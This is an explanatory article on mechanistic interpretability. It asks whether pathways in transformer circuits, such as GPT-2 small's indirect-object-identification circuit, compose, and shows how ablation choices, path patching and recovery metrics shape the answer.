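# Do the pathways of a neural network circuit compose? Testing by ablation

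## What is a pathway in a circuit, and what would it mean for pathways to compose?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its output by examining the values inside it. Researchers usually pick one behaviour that a model performs reliably, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and look for a circuit, which is a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces the behaviour. A circuit usually contains several pathways, the routes along which information travels from input to output. Researchers often find and test each pathway separately, which doesn't show whether the pathways form a working whole when put together. That depends on where they meet inside the network and on what "compose" means.

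### From a prompt to a logit difference

Most published circuits come from transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities for the next token. To study a choice between two answers, researchers usually measure the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct token minus the logit of a chosen wrong token. A positive difference means the correct token is more probable than the wrong one, and each extra unit multiplies the odds in its favor by about 2.7.

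Each token position has its own vector, a long list of numbers, which starts as an encoding of the token and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each of these components reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the original encoding plus the outputs of all the components so far. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (layer normalisation) and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

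Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector from the stream at the current position, and a key vector and a value vector from the stream at that position and every earlier one. The dot products of the query with the keys determine how much weight each position gets, and the head's output is the weighted sum of the values. The query and keys therefore determine where the head copies from, and the values determine what it copies. A head "attends to" a token when that token's weight is large.

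An MLP works on one position at a time. Because it is nonlinear, running two inputs through it together generally gives a different result from running them through separately and adding the outputs. This causes much of the trouble with composing pathways.

### Routes through the network

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) describes the standard way to represent a model as a computational graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one node to a later one whenever the output of the first can contribute to the input of the second. Because the residual stream carries every output forward, edges also join nodes in distant layers. A circuit is a sparse subgraph responsible for a behaviour. Researchers choose how finely to divide the model into nodes, and this choice greatly affects how many there are. The models that Li and Subramani studied have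 between 234 and 1,188 nodes if each head and MLP is a node, and more than 229,000 if each MLP neuron is a node.

A pathway is a route through this graph from input to output, or a named group of such routes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, point out that a claim about routes can be more specific than a claim about nodes, for example that a head matters for what it passes to a later head but not for what it sends straight to the output. Other papers use the term more loosely. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, treat each single edge as a pathway, while *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts whole layers of image-and-text models into a "grounding" pathway and a "hallucination" pathway.

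The idea that a network *has* separable routes comes from its skip connections, the direct links that carry the stream past each component unchanged. Take a network with two blocks, *f* and then *g*. Its output is

*y* = *x* + *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x* + *f*(*x*)).

If both blocks are linear, the last term splits into *g*(*x*) + *g*(*f*(*x*)), and the output is a sum of four routes: past both blocks, through *f* only, through *g* only, and through both. Each added block doubles the number of routes, so a linear network of *L* blocks is exactly a sum of 2^*L* routes, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) show in *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation*. A model with 24 blocks (12 attention layers and 12 MLPs) would have about 16.8 million routes.

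The split fails when *g* is nonlinear. Suppose that *x* and *f*(*x*) both equal 1, and that *g* outputs only the amount by which its input exceeds 1. The two inputs together sum to 2, so *g* outputs 1, but either input alone gives 0. There is no sensible way to divide that output between the route through *f* and the route around it. Now suppose instead that *g* outputs its input up to a maximum of 1. The two inputs together again give 1, but each alone also gives 1, so adding the separate results would count the output twice.

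Such routes can still be handled one at a time. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each route its own copy of the input, which turns the formula into *g*(*f*(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*(*x*₁) + *x*₀, and then change one copy while leaving the others alone. This lets them adjust each route separately, but the routes' contributions are not all separate, because *x*₂ and *x*₃ are still inside the same *g*.

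How much this matters in practice has been disputed for a decade. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, deleted blocks from trained image-recognition networks and found that most single deletions changed the error little. They concluded that the routes "do not strongly depend on each other". I think this experiment, like any such test, supports a weaker conclusion, because error also holds steady when routes duplicate one another's work, and in that case removing one route makes its duplicate matter more. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, later worked out the expansion as a formula. In it, the leading term for a route through two blocks is the output of the earlier block multiplied by the *derivative* of the later one, not the result of running the two blocks in sequence, and longer routes bring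 in higher derivatives. Elhage and colleagues showed that if the attention weights of a one-layer, attention-only transformer are held fixed, its logits are a linear function of the tokens, so its routes do add. That result does not cover MLPs, which make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-studied circuit with several pathways is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examined how the model completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). Over 100,000 such prompts, the logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and the model ranked the correct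 name higher 99.3% of the time.

A simple procedure for solving the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues traced this procedure to 26 attention heads in seven classes. In their notation, head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and signal that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
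| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Copy information about the first "John" one place forward |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | Find "went" by means of that copied information and deliver a similar signal about the repeat |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers' attention away from "John" (S is for subject) |
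| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Backup name-mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | Matter little normally, more once researchers disable the name movers |
| Negative name-mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | Attend to names as the name movers do, but lower their logits |

Two pathways carry information about the repeated name to the S-inhibition heads. One runs through the duplicate-token heads, and the other through the previous-token and induction heads.

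The diagram omits the MLPs. Wang and colleagues intervened only on attention heads and let the MLPs run as usual, so a link from one head to another in their circuit represents several routes, some of which pass through MLPs. When the researchers removed every MLP after the first layer, the model could no longer do the task.

### Where pathways meet

Some pathways connect in series, where the output of one is the input of the next, and each contributes little without the others. The S-inhibition heads carry information about the position of the first "John" but don't attend to it directly, so they must get that information from earlier heads. Wang and colleagues checked this by replacing the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with altered name positions. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the S-inhibition heads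 themselves.

Pathways can also run in parallel and meet only at the output. The three name movers each add a push towards "Mary" to the stream at the final token, the negative name movers add a push the other way, and the pushes sum, apart from the final rescaling. Heads in earlier layers can still affect those in later ones, however. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that a change to heads 9.6 and 9.9 can reach the circuit's heads in layers 10 and 11, but not 9.0 and 9.7, which are in the same layer. Head 10.7, for example, was identified by McDougall and colleagues as a copy-suppression head, which lowers the score of a token that earlier components have already promoted. It is therefore in parallel with the name movers at the output and in series with them inside the network. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn that intervening on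 whole components gives the same results whether A affects the output through B, or affects it directly while B reads A and boosts or cancels its signal. Interventions on single routes can distinguish the two cases.

Finally, pathways can arrive at different inputs of one head. In an induction head, the current token supplies the query and a previous-token head supplies the key. In a name mover, the S-inhibition heads affect the query, and the value carries the name to be copied. These inputs multiply. The query times the key gives the attention score, and the attention weight times the value gives the output, so a name mover with a perfect query and an uninformative value has nothing useful to copy. Elhage and colleagues found the value input the easiest of the three to analyze, because two heads joined through it act like a single head with one fixed attention pattern and one fixed copying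 operation. Heads joined through a query or key do not reduce to a single head in this way.

Two pathways may also share an input. For example, the duplicate-token and induction pathways both feed into the value input of the S-inhibition heads. Tan and colleagues derived that, for small changes to a shared input, the joint effect differs from the sum of the separate effects by an amount that depends on the curvature of the network downstream. If the downstream network is linear, the leading term of this difference is zero.

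### Three claims in one word

"These pathways compose" can mean that the pathways are jointly sufficient, so the behaviour survives when we keep them and ablate everything else (replace its values with ones that lack the relevant information). It can mean that they are additive, so the effect of keeping several equals the sum of the effects of keeping each alone. Or it can mean that they are independent, so each does the same thing whatever state the others are in.

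If a head needs both its query pathway and its key pathway, the two together produce the whole behaviour and each alone produces none of it. Joint sufficiency therefore holds, but additivity fails. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an AND gate. Wang and colleagues describe the opposite case, an OR gate, in which either of two identical sub-circuits is sufficient, so the sum of their separate effects is twice the real total.

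Additivity can hold while independence fails. For example, each pathway alone might add 1 logit on every prompt, while the pair adds 3 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half. The pair's average effect is then 2, the sum of the individual effects, but on every prompt each pathway's contribution changes when the other is present.

If independence means that each pathway's effect on the score doesn't depend on the other pathway, then it implies additivity. But neither independence nor additivity guarantees joint sufficiency. Two pathways could each add 1 logit regardless of the other, while unidentified components account for more than a third of a 3.56-logit behaviour.

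Two signals in the IOI circuit have nearly additive effects. Wang and colleagues separated these signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads, one for the position of the first "John" and one for the name itself, and altered each by substituting outputs from modified sentences. Inverting the position signal lowered the average logit difference by 4.54 when the name signal was intact, by 4.41 when the name signal came from an unrelated name, and by 4.93 when it pointed to the wrong name. The sum of the two effects fits all six combinations of the signals with a mean error of 7% of the original logit difference. These are averages over many prompts, and an average can be additive even when the effects on individual prompts are not, as the half-and-half example shows.

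## How is one pathway isolated by ablating everything else?

To find out whether pathways work together, researchers first need to know what each one does alone. They usually run a keep-only test, in which they ablate everything outside one pathway and measure how much of the behaviour remains. In a knock-out test, they ablate only that pathway and measure how much of the behaviour is lost.

### The steps of a keep-only test

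Researchers first choose prompts on which the model shows the behaviour and pair each with a counterfactual prompt, an altered version that supplies the replacement values. The test detects only the parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For example, in one IOI prompt, John gives Mary a drink. If Mary gives the drink in the counterfactual, the right answer changes, but the model computes the same values in both runs before the second "John", so replacing those values has no effect. If the counterfactual uses the names Alice, Bob and Charlie instead, the earlier values differ too. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend narrow changes for exploring a model and, for confirming a circuit, prompts that vary everything the circuit supposedly depends on.

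*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods of finding circuits, fixes the pairs of original and counterfactual inputs in advance because the counterfactual partly defines the task. For example, if the counterfactual replaces one name with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one.

The next step is to choose a graph and mark the pathway in it. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, gives each edge a gate *z*, which is 1 if the edge belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. The input to a component *r* is then a sum over all earlier components:

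input to *r* = Σ [*z* · *a* + (1 − *z*) · *a*′],

where *a* is an earlier component's output on the normal prompt and *a*′ is its output on the counterfactual prompt. Each component computes its output from this mixed input, so information from the normal prompt reaches the end only along open edges.

Finally, researchers run the model with the gates set and record the logit difference. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer this measure to probability because components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the same addition changes the logit difference by roughly the same amount each time. Adding 2 to a logit might raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

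Two further runs give the scale, one with every edge open and one with every edge closed. Recovery is

(score with only the pathway kept − score with everything ablated) / (score of the full model − score with everything ablated).

If the full model scores 3.5, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the pathway 2.9, recovery is (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5), or 80%. A recovery of 0% means the pathway does no better than the fully ablated model, and 100% means it matches the full model. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used a simpler ratio, the circuit's score divided by the full model's score, which gives the same answer only if the fully ablated model scores zero.

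The baseline affects what a middling recovery means. Suppose the counterfactual prompt reverses the right answer, so the full model scores 3.5 and the fully ablated model −3.5. A pathway that leaves the model with no preference between the two answers scores 0, which counts as 50% recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that any damage can look like recovery here, because it weakens the wrong answer, and they advise checking the two logits separately.

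It also helps to compare the pathway with random sets of the same number of edges. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) did this with 100 random sets for each of 75 circuits, and every circuit outscored all of its random sets. This shows that not just any equally large part of the model would have done as well, but the test is easy to pass.

### What to put in place of the removed values

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with zeros. It is simple, but zero has no special meaning inside a network, and later components may never have received such an input in training. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of prompts. Resample ablation, the method in Senthil Kumar's formula, uses its output on one other prompt. An older method adds random noise to the token embeddings and uses the resulting values.

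*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the prompts. If every prompt calls for a name, the replacement values still carry the information that a name comes next, so the pathway only has to supply *which* name. Under zero ablation, the pathway also has to supply the information that a name comes next. The choice of ablation can change recovery a great deal for the same circuit.

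An experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows the same distinction in individual heads. They prompted GPT-2 small with text of the form "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number, and the model continued with another number 88.1% of the time. The rate fell to 82.5% when they put noise into the input of head 5.6, but was 88.0% when they gave the head a different number instead. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that the token is a number, information that is lost when noise is added but kept when one number replaces another. Someone studying how the model picks a plausible *larger* number would want to exclude this head, which only the second method does.

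Noising puts counterfactual values into a run on the normal prompt, and denoising puts normal values into a run on the counterfactual prompt. The keep-only test described above noises everything outside the pathway. Denoising the pathway and leaving everything else counterfactual is a different test, because a normal value copied from late in the network already includes the effects of every earlier component, whether or not that component is in the pathway. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a neuron that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring that neuron's output restores the answer, even though the neuron depends on an attention head that the experiment left in its counterfactual state. So denoising can show that a late component is enough to restore the behaviour without showing which routes supplied its input.

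### Nodes, edges and whole paths

The test also depends on whether researchers keep nodes or edges. Keeping a node preserves its output for every later component that receives it, including those outside the pathway. Keeping edges is stricter because each edge carries that output to only one component. Miller and colleagues note that Wang and colleagues described the IOI circuit as a set of edges but tested it by keeping whole heads. They recommend using edge ablations to test a circuit defined as a set of edges.

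Keeping only the chosen edges can still leave unwanted routes open when pathways share a component. Suppose one pathway runs from A through M to C, and another from B through M to D. Keeping both requires four edges: A to M, B to M, M to C and M to D. Those edges also form two unintended routes, from A through M to D and from B through M to C. No setting of the edge gates can close these two routes while keeping the intended ones, so separating them requires an intervention on whole paths.

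Testing whole paths is difficult because there are so many of them. Senthil Kumar's graph of GPT-2 small, which treats each head as a separate component, has only 2,041 edges. But in each of the 12 layers, a path can pass through one of 12 heads or none, and then through the MLP or not. That gives 26^12, or about 95 quadrillion, paths. Miller and colleagues left whole-path tests out of their experiments for this reason.

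### Path patching

Path patching is the standard intervention on whole paths. Wang and colleagues introduced a version that changed what one head sends to chosen later heads, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended it to any set of paths from input to output. The term has since been used more loosely, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), uses it for replacing the value on a single edge.

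Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give each path its own copy of the input. Where several later components read the same output, they copy the part of the graph that produces it, all the way back to the input, once for each reader. To run a keep-only test of chosen paths, they feed the normal prompt to those paths' copies of the input and the counterfactual prompt to all the others.

All the unchosen paths get the *same* counterfactual prompt. Suppose three components compute the same function and a later component averages their outputs. If all three get the same counterfactual prompt, the average is a value the network could produce on that prompt. Using three different prompts could give an average that doesn't occur on any prompt, and later layers might respond to it strangely. Sharing the prompt also saves computation, because the program can reuse the results from any part of the graph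 that depends only on the counterfactual.

To score a set of paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues take the gap between the patched output and the full model's output on each pair of prompts, usually as an absolute difference, and average it. They call this the average unexplained effect. Dividing it by the average gap when *every* path gets the counterfactual, and subtracting from 1, gives the proportion explained:

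proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect).

The proportion explained differs from recovery because it counts overshooting as an error. Suppose the full model scores 4 on each of two prompts, the fully ablated model scores 0, and the kept paths score 6 and 2. The average kept score is 4, so recovery is 100%. But the kept paths' scores are off by 2 on both prompts, so the proportion explained is 50%.

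Both scores measure whether the chosen paths are sufficient, not whether they are complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour that depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes a majority of these components has an average unexplained effect of zero, even if it leaves out others that do the same thing.

### Four paths through two blocks

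A small network shows why separate scores may not add up. It has two blocks, *f*₀ and *f*₁, with skip connections around both:

*Y* = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*) + *x*) + *f*₀(*x*) + *x*.

Let *f*₀(*x*) = 2*x* and *f*₁(*z*) = max(0, *z* − 2), so the second block outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 2. The normal input is 1 and the counterfactual input is 0. On the normal input, *f*₀ outputs 2, so *f*₁ receives 1 + 2 = 3 and outputs 1. The final output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. On the counterfactual input, all of these values are 0.

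With one copy of the input per path, this becomes

*Y* = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀.

To keep one path, set its copy to 1 and the other three to 0.

| Path kept | Calculation | Output | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around both blocks (*x*₀) | max(0, 0 − 2) + 0 + 1 | 1 | 25% |
| Through *f*₀ only (*x*₁) | max(0, 0 − 2) + 2 + 0 | 2 | 50% |
| Through *f*₁ only (*x*₂) | max(0, 1 − 2) + 0 + 0 | 0 | 0% |
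| Through *f*₀, then *f*₁ (*x*₃) | max(0, 2 − 2) + 0 + 0 | 0 | 0% |

The recoveries sum to 75%. The missing 25% is the output of *f*₁, which is active only when its input is above 2, and either path alone supplies at most 2. Keeping both paths into *f*₁ raises its input to 3, so it outputs 1 and recovers 25%. A researcher who tested the four paths one at a time might drop the last two as irrelevant.

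Coarser tests give different answers for the same network. Suppose the claim is that the path through *f*₀ and then *f*₁ produces the output. A test that keeps nodes would keep the input, *f*₀ and *f*₁, which make up the whole network, so recovery would be 100% instead of 0%. Denoising *f*₁ alone, by putting its normal output of 1 into the counterfactual run, gives 25% recovery. That figure is correct for *f*₁ as a component, but it doesn't show that *f*₁ needs two inputs at once.

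### Recovery above 100% and below 0%

Recovery can fall below 0% or exceed 100%, and it is not a percentage of a fixed total. If the second block is instead *f*₁(*z*) = −*z*/2, it subtracts from the output of the rest of the network. The full output is now −1.5 + 2 + 1 = 1.5, and the fully ablated output is still 0. The path through *f*₀ alone gives 2, a recovery of 133%, because *f*₁ no longer subtracts from it. The path around both blocks recovers 67%. The two paths through *f*₁ give −0.5 and −1, or −33% and −67%. The four figures sum to 100% because this version of the network is linear.

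Real circuits contain components that work against the behaviour, such as the negative name-mover heads in the IOI circuit, and leaving them out can inflate a circuit's score. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a circuit can seem to recover all of a behaviour when it includes half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones, and they call this an unsolved problem. One proposed remedy is to compare the whole output distribution, using KL divergence, instead of two logits. This penalises any departure from the full model, but that includes differences that have nothing to do with the task.

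A small denominator can also produce an extreme score. Suppose that the fully ablated model scores 0 on two prompts. On the first, the full model scores 0.1 and the pathway scores 1.1. On the second, they score 4 and 3. The recoveries are 1,100% and 75%, which average about 588%. Adding up the scores before dividing gives 4.1 / 4.1, or 100%. This avoids most of the problem, but it also lets overshoots and undershoots cancel, as they do here. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) concludes that large errors on prompts with small denominators are an artifact of the metric and do not indicate major defects in the circuit. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) marks a score as invalid when the denominator is too close to zero.

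A very large denominator causes the opposite problem. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that when a model is usually right and confident, its loss (the penalty for assigning low probability to the right token) is very high on counterfactual inputs. Measured against that loss, even a poor set of paths appears to explain nearly everything.

Keeping more of a model can also lower the score. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) ran keep-only tests on four models and found that, in three of them, keeping a larger part of the graph preserved the original prediction less often. According to the paper, this happens because ablating everything else puts the model in a state far from any it normally enters, and how far has little to do with whether the kept part is the right one. Low recovery is therefore weaker evidence against a pathway than it seems.

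### Searching for whole paths

Path patching tests paths that a researcher has already chosen. *IPE* (Isolating Path Effects; Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) searches for them automatically. Each measurement is a knock-out test that removes one path and leaves the rest of the model intact. The method subtracts the first component's contribution from the second component's input, recomputes the second component's output, and passes only the *change* in that output to the third component, continuing this way to the logits. A variant replaces the first component's contribution with its value on a counterfactual prompt instead of removing it.

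In the original four-path example, where *f*₁(*z*) = max(0, *z* − 2), removing the path through *f*₀ and then *f*₁ lowers the input of *f*₁ from 3 to 1 and its output from 1 to 0. This is a loss of 25% of the total, although the same path recovered 0% when kept alone. Removing the path through *f*₁ only also loses 25%, and removing the other two loses 50% and 25%. The four losses sum to 125%, while the recoveries summed to 75%, because removing either path into *f*₁ eliminates its whole output, so the losses count that output twice.

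The search runs backwards from the logits. At each step, it extends a partial path by one earlier component and drops the extended path if its effect is below a threshold. This saves a great deal of work, but it relies on the assumption that no complete path has a larger effect than the partial path it extends. That assumption can fail when routes cancel. If *f*₀(*x*) were −*x*, the two inputs to *f*₁ would always sum to zero, and the search could drop *f*₁ without testing either route into it, even if each would have a large effect alone. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard such a pair as unimportant on the prompts in question. This is reasonable for describing behaviour on those prompts, but not for predicting what happens when one of the two routes changes.

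On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, Brunello and colleagues recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit of Wang and colleagues but only 47.6% of its edges. They also entered the method in the MIB benchmark, which computes recovery at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Its two scores are CPR, the average recovery across sizes (higher is better), and CMD, the average distance of recovery from 1 (lower is better). The counterfactual variant had a CPR of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02, close to the leading 2.30 and 0.02, while plain removal had only 0.72 and 0.28. The counterfactual variant's two scores must come from different circuits, because circuits with a CPR of 2.24 would have a CMD of at least 1.24. Its CPR is high because CPR is higher for circuits that leave out components working against the answer.

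On a larger model, Qwen-2.5, the counterfactual variant scored 0.35 and 0.57 on the same task, not far from the 0.28 and 0.72 of a random ranking. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search found too few edges in this model. Even the good results are indirect evidence about paths. The benchmark accepts only edges, so Brunello and colleagues gave each edge the sum of the scores of all the paths through it, and the benchmark never tested a whole path by itself.

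*Skill Path* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the nonlinear blocks themselves. It writes the output of an MLP with two inputs as the output for the first input alone, plus the output for the second alone, plus a "compensation" term for the difference. In the four-path example, *f*₁(2 + 1) = *f*₁(2) + *f*₁(1) + compensation, or 1 = 0 + 0 + 1, and the compensation term is the 25% that no single path recovered. Each layer of GPT-2 small is split into 29 parts that sum to the layer's output. The paths are separate because the split assigns everything the inputs do jointly to compensation, which no path includes.

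To find the paths for a skill, such as continuing a repeated sequence, Chen and colleagues extract a circuit from each group of 10 texts that call for the skill. They do the same for two altered versions of each text, one that keeps the context but not the skill and one that keeps only the last token. A path belongs to the skill if it often appears in circuits from the original texts but not in those from the altered ones.

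Chen and colleagues then removed each skill's paths (between 325 and 622 of them) from the circuits. The circuits then gave the original answer at most 8% of the time, compared with 18% to 30% when 500 random paths were removed. This shows that the skill paths matter more than random ones, but not that each set is specific to its skill, because removing any of the six sets had this effect on all six kinds of text. For example, removing the paths for learning from examples in the prompt left almost no correct answers on texts that only required information about the previous token. Chen and colleagues expect some of this because they believe that complex skills contain simpler ones, but general damage to the model would look the same. They did not run a keep-only test because the skill paths leave out the effects of context and of the last token, so they could not reproduce the full output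 alone.

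## How much does the recovery score depend on how the ablation is done?

Across several tests, the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small has kept anywhere from 22% to about 150% of the full model's logit difference. Only the test changed, so a recovery score depends on the procedure as well as the pathway. Researchers check whether pathways add up by comparing the score of several pathways together with the score of each alone, and this comparison means little unless all the scores come from the same procedure.

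### Six choices and two circuits

Miller and colleagues list six choices in an ablation test: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths, what to replace the removed values with, which token positions to ablate, whether to noise or denoise, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything outside it. They compared seven earlier papers and found no two made the same six choices.

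Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference. They kept the circuit's heads only at the token positions where the circuit uses them, and replaced all other head outputs with their averages over prompts with three different names. This left many connections outside the circuit intact, such as those directly from the previous-token heads to the name movers. When Miller and colleagues ablated these connections too, the typical score rose to nearly 150%. The circuit as Wang and colleagues drew it therefore favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, and matches the model less closely than the version they tested.

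Smaller changes also affected the score. It fell when the replacement values came from one prompt instead of an average, though the drop for edges was not statistically significant. It also fell when the test ignored the circuit's token positions. It rose steadily with the number of prompts in the average (Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template). The score was also higher for sentences that name the giver first.

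Variengien, one of the circuit's discoverers, later tested it with causal scrubbing, a method related to path patching. Every route outside the circuit received a prompt with the same template but random names. In the first experiment, routes could pass through any MLP but only through the circuit's own attention heads, at the right positions and inputs. The circuit kept 50% of the logit difference. In the second, Variengien allowed only direct connections between the circuit's heads, plus routes that supplied some of their inputs from the token embeddings, and the circuit kept 22%. The standard deviations across prompts were 57 and 64 percentage points, but the averages over 100 prompts should be accurate to within about 6 points.

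| What stayed intact | Replacement values | Share of logit difference kept |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit's heads, with all their connections | Mean | 87% |
| Only the circuit's edges | Mean | About 150% |
| Routes through the circuit's heads and any MLPs | Another prompt | 50% |
| Direct routes between the circuit's heads | Another prompt | 22% |

Variengien gave two reasons for the drop from 87%. First, substituting values from another prompt does more damage here than substituting averages. Second, in the original test the name movers could still read the induction heads' correct output directly, which the circuit doesn't allow. Variengien considered the circuit one of the best small sets of routes for this task, but concluded that many other routes matter too.

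A stricter test doesn't always lower the score. The last three tests all kept fewer connections than the first, but one raised the score and two lowered it. In other models, switching from nodes to edges had the opposite effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits for copying a repeated sequence in five models and found that keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's nodes, instead of only its chosen edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

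The second circuit that Miller and colleagues examined in detail completes argument names in Python documentation, in a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs. Heimersheim and Janiak, who found this "docstring" circuit, kept its heads and took all other values from another prompt. The circuit gave the right answer on 58% of prompts, against 56% for the full model. Ablating the connections outside the circuit lowered the score when the replacement values came from another prompt, but using averages instead gave a much higher score. Restricting the heads to the circuit's token positions also lowered the score, although the same restriction raised it for the IOI circuit.

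Senthil Kumar reports even larger differences between ablation types for newer docstring circuits, which were found by a search that used values from counterfactual prompts. Under mean ablation, the circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B had zero accuracy, while a third, in Llama-3.2-1B, still reached 92%. The pattern suggests that scores depend more on the type of ablation as researchers ablate more edges. If so, the scores of single pathways should be especially sensitive to it, because testing one pathway alone means ablating more of the model than testing the whole circuit.

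### Information in the replacement values

If a replacement value carries some of the information under study, the ablated parts still contribute to the behaviour, and the recovery score attributes their contribution to the kept part.

In an early version of their work, Wang and colleagues replaced each head's output with its average over IOI prompts from the same template, and found that ablating the duplicate-token and induction heads had little effect. Every one of those prompts repeats a name, so the average still contained the information that some name was repeated, though not which one, and later heads could use this. Averaging over prompts with three different names fixed the problem.

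Replacement values can also favour a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. When they ablated the whole model using averages, it was right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. When they used values from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, neither the model nor the circuit was ever right, because those values pushed the model towards the other sport.

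The most extreme example comes from *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026), which studies flyvis, a network that estimates motion in video and whose wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system. Flyvis has 604 classes of connections. Dhawan searched for small sets of connections that could reproduce the network's output with all the others ablated. A set passed if the direction and strength of the estimated motion, and the overall activity, stayed close enough to the full model's on at least six of eight clips.

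When Dhawan set the ablated connections to zero, the search found no passing set of up to 60 connections in any of ten models. When each ablated connection instead carried its average current from the same clip, the search succeeded in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of these 16 sets contained any route from the light-sensing cells to the output. In the other 13, the kept connections could not have carried information from the video to the output by themselves, so the replacement currents supplied it. A connection's average current differs between a clip of leftward motion and one of rightward motion, so averaging over time can preserve information about direction even though it removes moment-to-moment changes.

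For later measurements, Dhawan took averages from clips whose motion ran in different directions from the test clip's. Checking for leaks is also simple in principle, because a set of connections with no route from input to output should fail.

Leaks of this kind can make pathways look more independent than they are. Suppose pathway A works only with information from pathway B. If B's replacement values still carry that information, A appears to work without B.

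### Can recovery be read as a proportion?

It can be misleading to read a recovery of 50% as meaning that the pathway accounts for half of the effect. Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) show this in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, which studies how CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, recognises abstract concepts such as anger in icons. They approximated each MLP with a large set of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and traced the features that led to each concept. For anger, these might respond to colours, faces or fire.

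They then kept only the circuit's features and ablated the rest with random noise. The logit for the right concept was close to its value with everything ablated, and no better than when they kept the same number of randomly chosen features. They then restored features from outside the circuit, starting with the most active. Restoring 3% of these brought the logit to 0.50 of its normal value, and restoring 4% brought it to 0.98.

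This ratio doesn't subtract the score of the fully ablated model. In the control conditions, which stayed close to that score, the ratio was between 0.22 and 0.24. If the baseline is about 0.22, the recovery score jumps from roughly 36% to 98%, an even steeper rise than in the ratio.

When Ding and colleagues restored the same outside features around a random set instead of the circuit, they recovered almost nothing, so the last 1% of features did not perform most of the computation. The circuit and the outside features each recover almost nothing alone, but together they recover nearly everything. As with the AND gate, the output can't be divided into shares. Ding and colleagues call the circuit necessary but not sufficient. However, their ablation used strong noise, so part of the jump in recovery may come from removing noise that had swamped the circuit, rather than from information in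 the restored features.

A pathway can therefore have a low recovery score even when the behaviour depends on it completely. A recovery of 50% also doesn't mean that whatever accounts for the other half is large or hard to find.

### The choice of metric

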